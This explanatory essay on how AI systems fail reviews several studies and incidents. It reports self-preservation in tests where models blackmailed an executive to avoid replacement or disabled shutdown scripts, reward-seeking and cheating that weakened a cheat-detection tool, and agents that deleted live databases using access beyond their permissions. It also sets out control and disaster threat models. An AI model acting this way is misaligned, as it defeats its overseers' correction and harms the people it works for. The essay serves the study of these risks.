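Training on more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking because working out what the grader wants helps with every task, while narrower habits get less practice as variety grows. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If it trains on ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 rounds of reinforcement. If it trains on 1,000 kinds, that habit gets about one round. The habit of working out what the grader wants gets up to 1,000 rounds in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with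 a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

This complicates the usual remedy for wrong goals, which is more varied training. Putting the coin in random places fixed the CoinRun agent because "go right" then scored badly. More variety would not expose a reward-seeker in the same way, because a reward-seeker does whatever scores well in each environment. Thorstad may be right that broader training makes crude substitutes such as "go right" rarer, but it may not make reward-seeking rarer.

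### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Some models have sought leverage over people in tests even though they hadn't learned to cheat and nobody was attacking them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model has been told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads that the company is changing direction and that an executive named Kyle plans to replace the model that afternoon. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model could threaten to expose the affair before Kyle replaces it.

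| Model | How often it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Many models stated in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong but still chose it as the best way to protect their position or goal. Some blackmailed when they faced only a threat of replacement or only a conflict over goals. Direct instructions against such behavior made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

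Later Claude models did much better in these tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, which may partly explain its low rate.

### Refusing to shut down

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, designed a much less dramatic test. A model works through simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will trigger a script that shuts down the computer it is working on. Some models rewrote or disabled the script and kept working. In the first published results, from 2025, o3 did this in seven of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

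*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the group's earlier experiment to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. The newer models included Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which sometimes interfered with shutdown. When models were explicitly told not to interfere, the highest rate of interference was 97%, while other models rarely or never interfered. Newer models were therefore not consistently safer than o3.

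Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model is told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it can't do both. When they told the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, that allowing the shutdown took priority even if it left the problems unfinished, the models stopped resisting. If the models had valued their own survival, a clearer instruction shouldn't have been enough to change their behavior.

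This explains much of the early result but not all of the later ones. Palisade also varied how strong and clear the instruction was, and some models still interfered. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put rules meant to outrank a user's requests. That pattern suggests the models were so intent on finishing a task that they gave too little weight to an instruction that would stop them, not that they feared shutdown. Mythos 5 similarly gave too little weight to evidence that its surroundings were real.

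### How much a staged test can show

Lynch and colleagues concede that their scenarios are contrived. They put the threat and the compromising secret close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other options. Readers of fiction expect an author to use a detail like Kyle's affair, and a model trained on fiction may have learned to continue the story that way. The 96% blackmail rate therefore applies to one carefully arranged situation and doesn't estimate how often office assistants blackmail their users.

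Several results are harder to dismiss as products of a test's storyline. The shutdown test has no villain or secret, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used environments from real training. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 happened during tests, but they did real harm to outside companies that no script had called for.

The objection that the models were role-playing is stronger, since Claude models behaved worse under another name, which suggests that they were partly playing a character. But an agent with access to a real mailbox sends the same email whether it has a lasting aim or is playing a schemer. The difference affects what the agent does next, because a role usually depends on cues in the text and may disappear when the scene changes, while an aim of the model's own would persist.

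Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Suspicion therefore seems to have lowered the rate, whereas critics would expect it to raise the rate if the model misbehaved only because it recognized that the scenario was fictional. This result should be read with caution, because what Mythos 5 said about whether a situation was real often had little effect on what it did.

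Good test results are harder to trust for newer models because these models can recognize tests, and a model that seeks reward has a strong reason to pass a safety test it recognizes. Højmark and colleagues show this kind of reward-seeking in a model that sides with users over its grader because it reasons that graders will reward this.

### How close these models came

The table applies the four conditions for sustained power-seeking to the main cases.

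| System | Lasting aim | Planning | Model of its overseers | Use for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cheating model | Similar misbehaviour in many tests, but no long run | Within a task | Yes | Yes, it weakened a tool for catching cheats |
| Late version of o3 | Follows the grader it expects | Within a task | Yes | Not tested |
| Models that blackmailed | Partly supplied by the prompt | A few steps | Yes | Yes, to avoid replacement |
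| Models that resisted shutdown | Finishing a list of problems | A few steps | Little needed | Yes, until the list is finished |

Anthropic's cheating model and the models that blackmailed came closest to competently pursuing a wrong goal. They had a working understanding of their overseers and a use for power, and they planned well enough for a short task. None of the experiments showed that a model had a lasting aim. The blackmail tests end soon after the model sends its email, and a model that resists shutdown so it can solve another problem has no evident reason to resist once it has solved them all.

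Planning no longer looks like the main obstacle. Models have worked coherently for many hours in real break-ins and for days in the espionage campaign, but their goals came from people or an assigned task. Researchers haven't shown a model keeping an unassigned goal for that long.

Reward-seeking is the most plausible such aim, because training can carry it into every new conversation. It might still be fairly harmless. A model that seeks only a good score on its current task gains little from a year-long plan, and developers could control it by offering approval. That control would depend on the model believing that a grader was present and couldn't be fooled or taken over. A more capable model would have more ways to fool or take over its grader, and the possibility of taking it over would give the model a reason to seek power.

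## Measuring whether AI errors are consistent or random

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in nearly every run of one staged test, while o3 interfered with its own shutdown in only a few runs of another. If a wrong goal causes a system's failures, the same failure should presumably recur whenever the same situation does, whereas a confused system should fail only some of the time or in different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the errors of several language models are. They found that errors vary more between attempts as tasks get longer, and took this as a sign that future failures will look more like accidents than like the pursuit of wrong goals. The finding is fairly solid for the models they tested, but the inference about future failures is much weaker.

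### Splitting an error in two

The method is to give a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the correct one. The average error then splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance measures how widely the separate answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

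error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes are entirely random.

On a task that a model can only pass or fail, error-incoherence equals the probability p that the model passes. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, and dividing the variance by this total gives p. A model that fails half the time has a squared bias of 0.25, a variance of 0.25 and an error-incoherence of 50%.

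For a set of pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a failure picked at random would turn into a success if the model tried the same task again.

### What happened as tasks got longer

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, as well as questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also worked as agents on SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks in which automatic tests check each repair.

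Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. They asked the leading models for a probability for every option, so that an unsure model could spread probability across the options instead of guessing one.

On every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, though this is an extreme case that the researchers picked for its high variance.

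To check whether longer reasoning was simply a sign of a harder question, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors varied much more in the longer half. By contrast, a larger reasoning budget improved the models' accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

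Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and doesn't change the bias. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.2, for example, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent often can't use this method because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

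### Larger models

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. On the easy groups, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest group, larger models had higher error-incoherence, because bias fell with size about as fast as on easy questions but variance fell much more slowly. Error-incoherence on the hardest group also rose with size for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

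A second experiment used much smaller networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The researchers trained them to imitate a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the lowest point, and variance measured how widely the end points spread.

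As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same held for powerful AI, wrong goals would diminish before unreliability did. But every example in the training data led to the intended point, so the networks had no rival goal to learn. The experiment therefore lacked the ambiguity about goals that the coin created in CoinRun.

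The third comparison is a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, ran in 2023. Four people trained in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and organisations. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence.

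Even if the raters were right, a less coherent entity would not necessarily be less powerful. One commenter on the research thought Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that share halves, effectiveness still grows fivefold.

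### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

On the basis of these results, Hägele and colleagues think that advanced AI may tend to fail in the manner of an industrial accident, and less often by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. They give the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

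The researchers make an exception for goals that training itself rewards. In their account, bias arises when a model misses the objective it was trained on, or when that objective differs from what its designers wanted. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it does not reduce the second. The errors of a very capable model trained with a faulty grader would therefore be mostly consistent, so the researchers recommend relatively more work on reward hacking.

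The tasks in the study had clear correct answers, so this second source of bias was nearly absent. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that learned to get high scores from a fallible grader.

### Objections and replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects, among other things, that error-incoherence ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 100%, even though it hardly ever failed and could be extremely good at achieving its goals. One of the researchers replied that such a model would still be less worrying, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. The reply assumes that one short-lived pursuit can't do lasting damage, and the danger of single failures is a separate question.

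RobertM also thought the original announcement overstated the results on size. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The researcher answered that two of the three comparisons between intelligence and error-incoherence showed a clear positive relationship. But those two were the survey, which recorded opinions, and the experiment with tiny networks. The third, which was the only one to measure real language models, gave the mixed result.

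Another objection is that the measure treats a lack of ability as bias. A tiny network that misses the lowest point of the bowl is not pursuing some other target. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would make perfectly consistent errors without scheming. The researcher accepted the point about the broken model. A defender of the paper added that the scores of very simple systems matter little because the paper is about very capable ones. That is fair, but capable systems such as KataGo also have gaps in their skills.

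### Do harder questions explain the trend?

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the result on task length was trivial. The commenter argued that everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, while there is no reason to expect wrong goals to be more common on them, so ordinary mistakes must account for a larger share of the error.

Many ordinary mistakes count as bias rather than variance. For example, a model that can never solve a certain problem fails the same way every time. On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it falls as the task gets harder. The arithmetic therefore did not guarantee the rise in error-incoherence that the researchers found.

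Another critic had a better explanation. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any answer. Attempts with more reasoning would then produce a wider range of answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question can't rule this out.

If this critic is right, the trend is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. It would still help predict errors, since long tasks would produce scattered errors whatever the cause. But errors on questions with four fixed options are a poor basis for predicting errors in a long project, where an agent can test its work and discover that an argument was wrong.

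### Schemers and the case for optimism

RobertM complained that the paper practically assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well until they have a real opportunity to do otherwise. The researcher disagreed, arguing that a system that consistently brings about an unwanted outcome has high bias. This is true if the measurements include the situations in which the system would misbehave. On GPQA, the same system would be answering science questions, and its few errors could be as random as any other system's. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need well-defined correct answers, which limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

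They also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed objective. RobertM replied, with the help of an answer from Claude, that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which language models do very well. Training searches for useful behaviour instead of choosing at random. The researcher agreed that every interesting property is rare in this sense and takes work to produce. But developers are putting a lot of work into agents that can complete long projects, so rarity alone is a weak reason to expect those agents to fail.

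The paper's defender in the comments made the best case for it. Many alignment researchers expect skills to carry over to new situations better than goals do. A system whose skills carried over better than its goals would know how to get what it was after, so it would usually fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent does. If capable models instead fail at random, that is evidence against this expectation. The defender still called the results "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than scheming.

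### A new name for the measure

Another member of the team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. People also use "coherence" to mean how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related, but the research did not cover either.

The team then revised the paper and the announcement. They now call the measure "error-incoherence" in the paper. In the announcement, they state that the measure is separate from the overall error rate, call its relationship with intelligence "inconsistent", and present the results as only "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They still predict occasional industrial accidents and less consistent pursuit of misaligned goals in the paper's abstract.

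### Consistent failure without a wrong goal

Some failures from earlier experiments show how little the score reveals about goals. Suppose that a Go program loses 97% of its games to someone who knows the ring trick. The other rows treat blackmail and the upload of malware as failures:

| Behaviour | Failure rate | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program facing the ring trick | 97% | 0.9409 | 0.0291 | 3% |
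| Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail scenario | 96% | 0.9216 | 0.0384 | 4% |
| A failure decided by a coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5, restarted just before it committed to uploading malware | 45% | 0.2025 | 0.2475 | 55% |

The Go program and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same score, although the Go program has the right goal and a false belief, while Opus 4 was protecting its position or the goal in its prompt.

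Mythos 5 scores as more random than a coin flip, but in the original incident it got around one obstacle after another. An attack that happens in 45% of runs can be as well organised as one that happens in every run.

Error-incoherence compares the outcomes of separate runs, so it does not show whether the actions within one run fit together in pursuit of a goal. An agent that picked a new wrong goal at the start of every run could have high error-incoherence and still pursue each goal skilfully. For a system that could do serious harm in a single run, behaviour within that run matters more than consistency across runs.

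### How long agents can stay on course

The non-profit METR measures something closer to this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

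Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a new set of tasks for METR's latest update, including much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

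The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older set contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

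*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Hägele and colleagues warn that variance usually builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. For example, a hypothetical agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it learned to notice and repair nine out of ten of those mistakes, it would have the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

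The two lines of research are compatible, since an agent can complete half of its week-long tasks and fail the rest haphazardly. The researcher who replied to RobertM made the similar point that developers work hard to reduce total error but not to change how it splits between bias and variance.

In METR's data, many failures at these lengths also seem consistent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pass-or-fail formula gives an error-incoherence of at most about 17%, whatever the success rate on the mixed third. Missing skills probably explain most of the repeated failures. But the formula counts only passes and failures, so an agent that failed in a different way each time would also look consistent.

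An agent that can stay on course for a week's worth of work could do the same in pursuit of a wrong goal. This weakens the hope that a powerful AI would be too disorganised to be dangerous. But METR's figures come mostly from software tasks that a program can check, and models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gaining and keeping power over people would require a lot of judgement, and the agent would have no automatic test of whether each step had worked. Current agents could probably sustain such a plan for much less than a week's worth of work.

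## Whether one erratic failure can be a catastrophe

Hägele and colleagues forecast that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents. Such accidents have killed thousands of people, so the forecast doesn't rule out catastrophe, even if it can sound reassuring beside the prospect of an AI that seeks power. The harm a breakdown can do depends largely on what people have connected the AI to.

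### Six steps to a disaster

Suppose a disaster requires six specific actions, and an erratic system takes each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that it takes all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A system that aims for the disaster and gets each step right 90% of the time has a 53% chance. This difference is the main reason for thinking that breakdowns cause only minor accidents.

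The gap shrinks quickly if people have already arranged some of the steps:

| Steps already arranged | Erratic system | Purposeful system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 53% | About 530,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 729 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 90% | 9 |

In the bottom row, most of the danger comes from the surroundings, such as a database that a single command can erase, with no backup and nobody who has to approve the command.

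Assuming that the steps are independent can make the risk look too small or too large. It looks too small when one mistake makes every harmful step more likely. Suppose an agent mistakes a real environment for a test environment in 1% of runs, and then takes each harmful step with probability 0.9. In the other runs, the probability is about 0.092, so the average for each step is still 0.1. But the chance that the agent takes all six steps is now about one in 190, and almost all of that comes from the runs with the mistake.

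The estimated risk is too high when people notice the first harmful step and cut off the system's access, because the later steps then become much less likely. An erratic system may also undo its own progress or take the necessary steps in the wrong order.

A rare failure also becomes likely over enough attempts. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million independent attempts, and popular AI products handle far more requests than that.

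### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system falsely reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack if the warning system detected incoming missiles, so the weapons, the plan and the chain of command were already in place. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to assess the alarm. He judged it false because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether he reported the alarm to his superiors. They might also have doubted it, so nobody knows how close it came to starting a war.

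Petrov could catch the error because he had information that didn't come from the satellites. Engineers later corrected the fault in a similar way, by checking the satellites' readings against those of a satellite in a different orbit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router was ordinary software that learned nothing, but its failure in 2012 fits the six-step model closely. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes five oversights that came first:

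1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order, and didn't retest the function.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code that used Power Peg's old activation signal.
4. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.
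5. Knight had no automatic control that would halt the router if it behaved strangely.

After that, an ordinary customer order was enough to trigger the failure. On 1 August, Power Peg received 212 such orders and kept trading after filling them. It made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, had sold another $3.15 billion's worth by mistake, and lost more than $460 million.

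Staff had a chance to prevent this. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Trading continued until Knight stopped the router from sending orders.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected the limit to the router. At that morning's average trading rate, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic stop could therefore have kept the loss small even if no one understood the fault.

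### Agents that deleted live data

AI agents have since caused similar but smaller accidents. In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for the start-up PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and the backups. Deleting the database took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Nobody could realistically have intervened in that time, so only a precaution taken beforehand would have helped, such as a key that couldn't delete anything or a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

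*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July after mistaking it for the test version, and that backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames the unrestricted permissions the developer had given the model.

Other reports describe equally sudden losses. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a claim that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, identifies the show as a Swedish reality competition.

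These agents didn't behave like the random system in the six-step model. Opus 5 acted on a false belief, and the agent at PocketOS needed some skill to find and use the key. But nothing in these accounts suggests any of them had a lasting aim. One badly judged action did the damage because the agent had the access to carry it out.

### How a breakdown becomes large

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are almost unavoidable in tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody foresees or can follow at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event triggers the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

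Knight's router had both properties. Staff could see a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, and their attempted repair spread the fault. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards can make a system harder to understand, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. A simple cut-off may therefore be safer than a complex one.

In 1983, Petrov had a few minutes to catch the mistake. Companies adopt AI agents partly for their speed, so they face commercial pressure to remove the pauses in which somebody might notice an error.

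A breakdown can also be large because many copies of one model fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day has a problem and the others can help. Ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. But if every agent is a copy of the same model and fails in response to the same event, such as a software update, all 1,000 could fail together about once in three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when all the agents fail together, no unaffected hospital is left to help.

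Using different models reduces this risk but may not remove it. One altered picture can fool several image classifiers, and the ring trick works against several Go programs.

Identical copies are also easier to correct. If a fleet of driverless cars shares software that misreads one kind of roadworks sign, every car that comes across such a sign might drive into the roadworks. But the company can withdraw or correct all the cars at once, provided the harm unfolds slowly enough for it to act.

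An attacker can make a breakdown much worse by supplying the planning that an erratic system lacks. In the six-step model, an attacker could arrange five of the steps and then try repeatedly to trigger the sixth. If each attempt had a 10% chance of working, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker could also search for an input that works almost every time and save it for when it would do the most harm. A hijacked agent might carry out several of the steps itself.

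If many organisations use the same model, a single adversarial input could work against all of them at once. A well-organised attacker could then cause coordinated harm, even if the weakness is only a gap in the model's skill.

### Does extinction require an opponent that adapts?

Killing everyone would be far harder than causing a catastrophe, because people live far apart and survivors of a disaster protect themselves. Those who think that only a wrong goal could cause extinction argue that something would have to overcome these countermeasures one after another, which an accident doesn't do. If a faulty agent shuts down a power grid, engineers can disconnect the agent and restore power, and it won't try to stop them.

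In the step model, each countermeasure adds a step. With 20 steps instead of six, the purposeful system still succeeds 12% of the time, while the erratic system's chance falls to one in 10²⁰. A purposeful system could also learn from a failed attempt and try something else, so the real gap would be wider.

The opposing argument is that people have already built things that can do enormous harm, and an erratic AI only has to set one of them off. Christiano allowed for this when he wrote that benign failures could threaten humanity's survival in high-stakes situations.

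Nuclear warning systems are the clearest case. A false alarm could start a war, and the governments fighting it would then do the planning, each adapting to the other. An AI that misjudged a biology experiment might contribute to the release of a dangerous pathogen, which could spread without further help from the AI and might evolve to escape immunity or drugs. A failure of power, water and other infrastructure across many countries could also kill a great many people, but it is the least convincing route to extinction because people could start repairs with nothing working against them.

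So extinction may well require something that keeps overcoming countermeasures, but that could be an enemy government or an evolving disease rather than an AI with a wrong goal. But a nuclear war or an epidemic would not necessarily kill everyone, and an erratic system could start one only where people had already set up most of the steps. The argument that an erratic failure could kill millions is therefore much stronger than the argument that it could kill everyone.

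### AI in nuclear command

Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States already uses partly automated systems to detect and track possible missile launches, but human operators still interpret the warnings. More AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors.

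Such tools might have caught the error in 1983, but that error came from a rare alignment of sunlight, clouds and satellite orbits, and a detector that learns from past data could fail on such rare input. Developers also have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train on. Agahi adds that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

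Agreements between the United States and China have focused on who makes the final decision. In 2024, they stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with advanced AI, and that such AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in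 charge of military AI*). The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

Requiring a human decision offers little protection if the person believes a false report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays a September 2026 CNN story about an intelligence report that, according to one of CNN's sources, "almost started a war". A chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship and had planes in the air before an analyst discovered that AI had generated the report.

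In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) compares this case with Petrov's and calls it a textbook example of automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. People made every decision about the ship, so a ban on autonomous military action would not have prevented the near miss.

Speed makes such errors harder to catch. Keating cites a report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, with the help of an AI command system called Maven. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating says the cause was probably outdated data in the system, though Maven's exact role is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to re-check the underlying intelligence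 before recommending a target.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, wants every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards against accidental or mistaken nuclear use in light of AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that governments are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks needed to manage the consequences. A fail-safe review could test whether officers have enough time and independent information to reject a false warning, as Petrov did.
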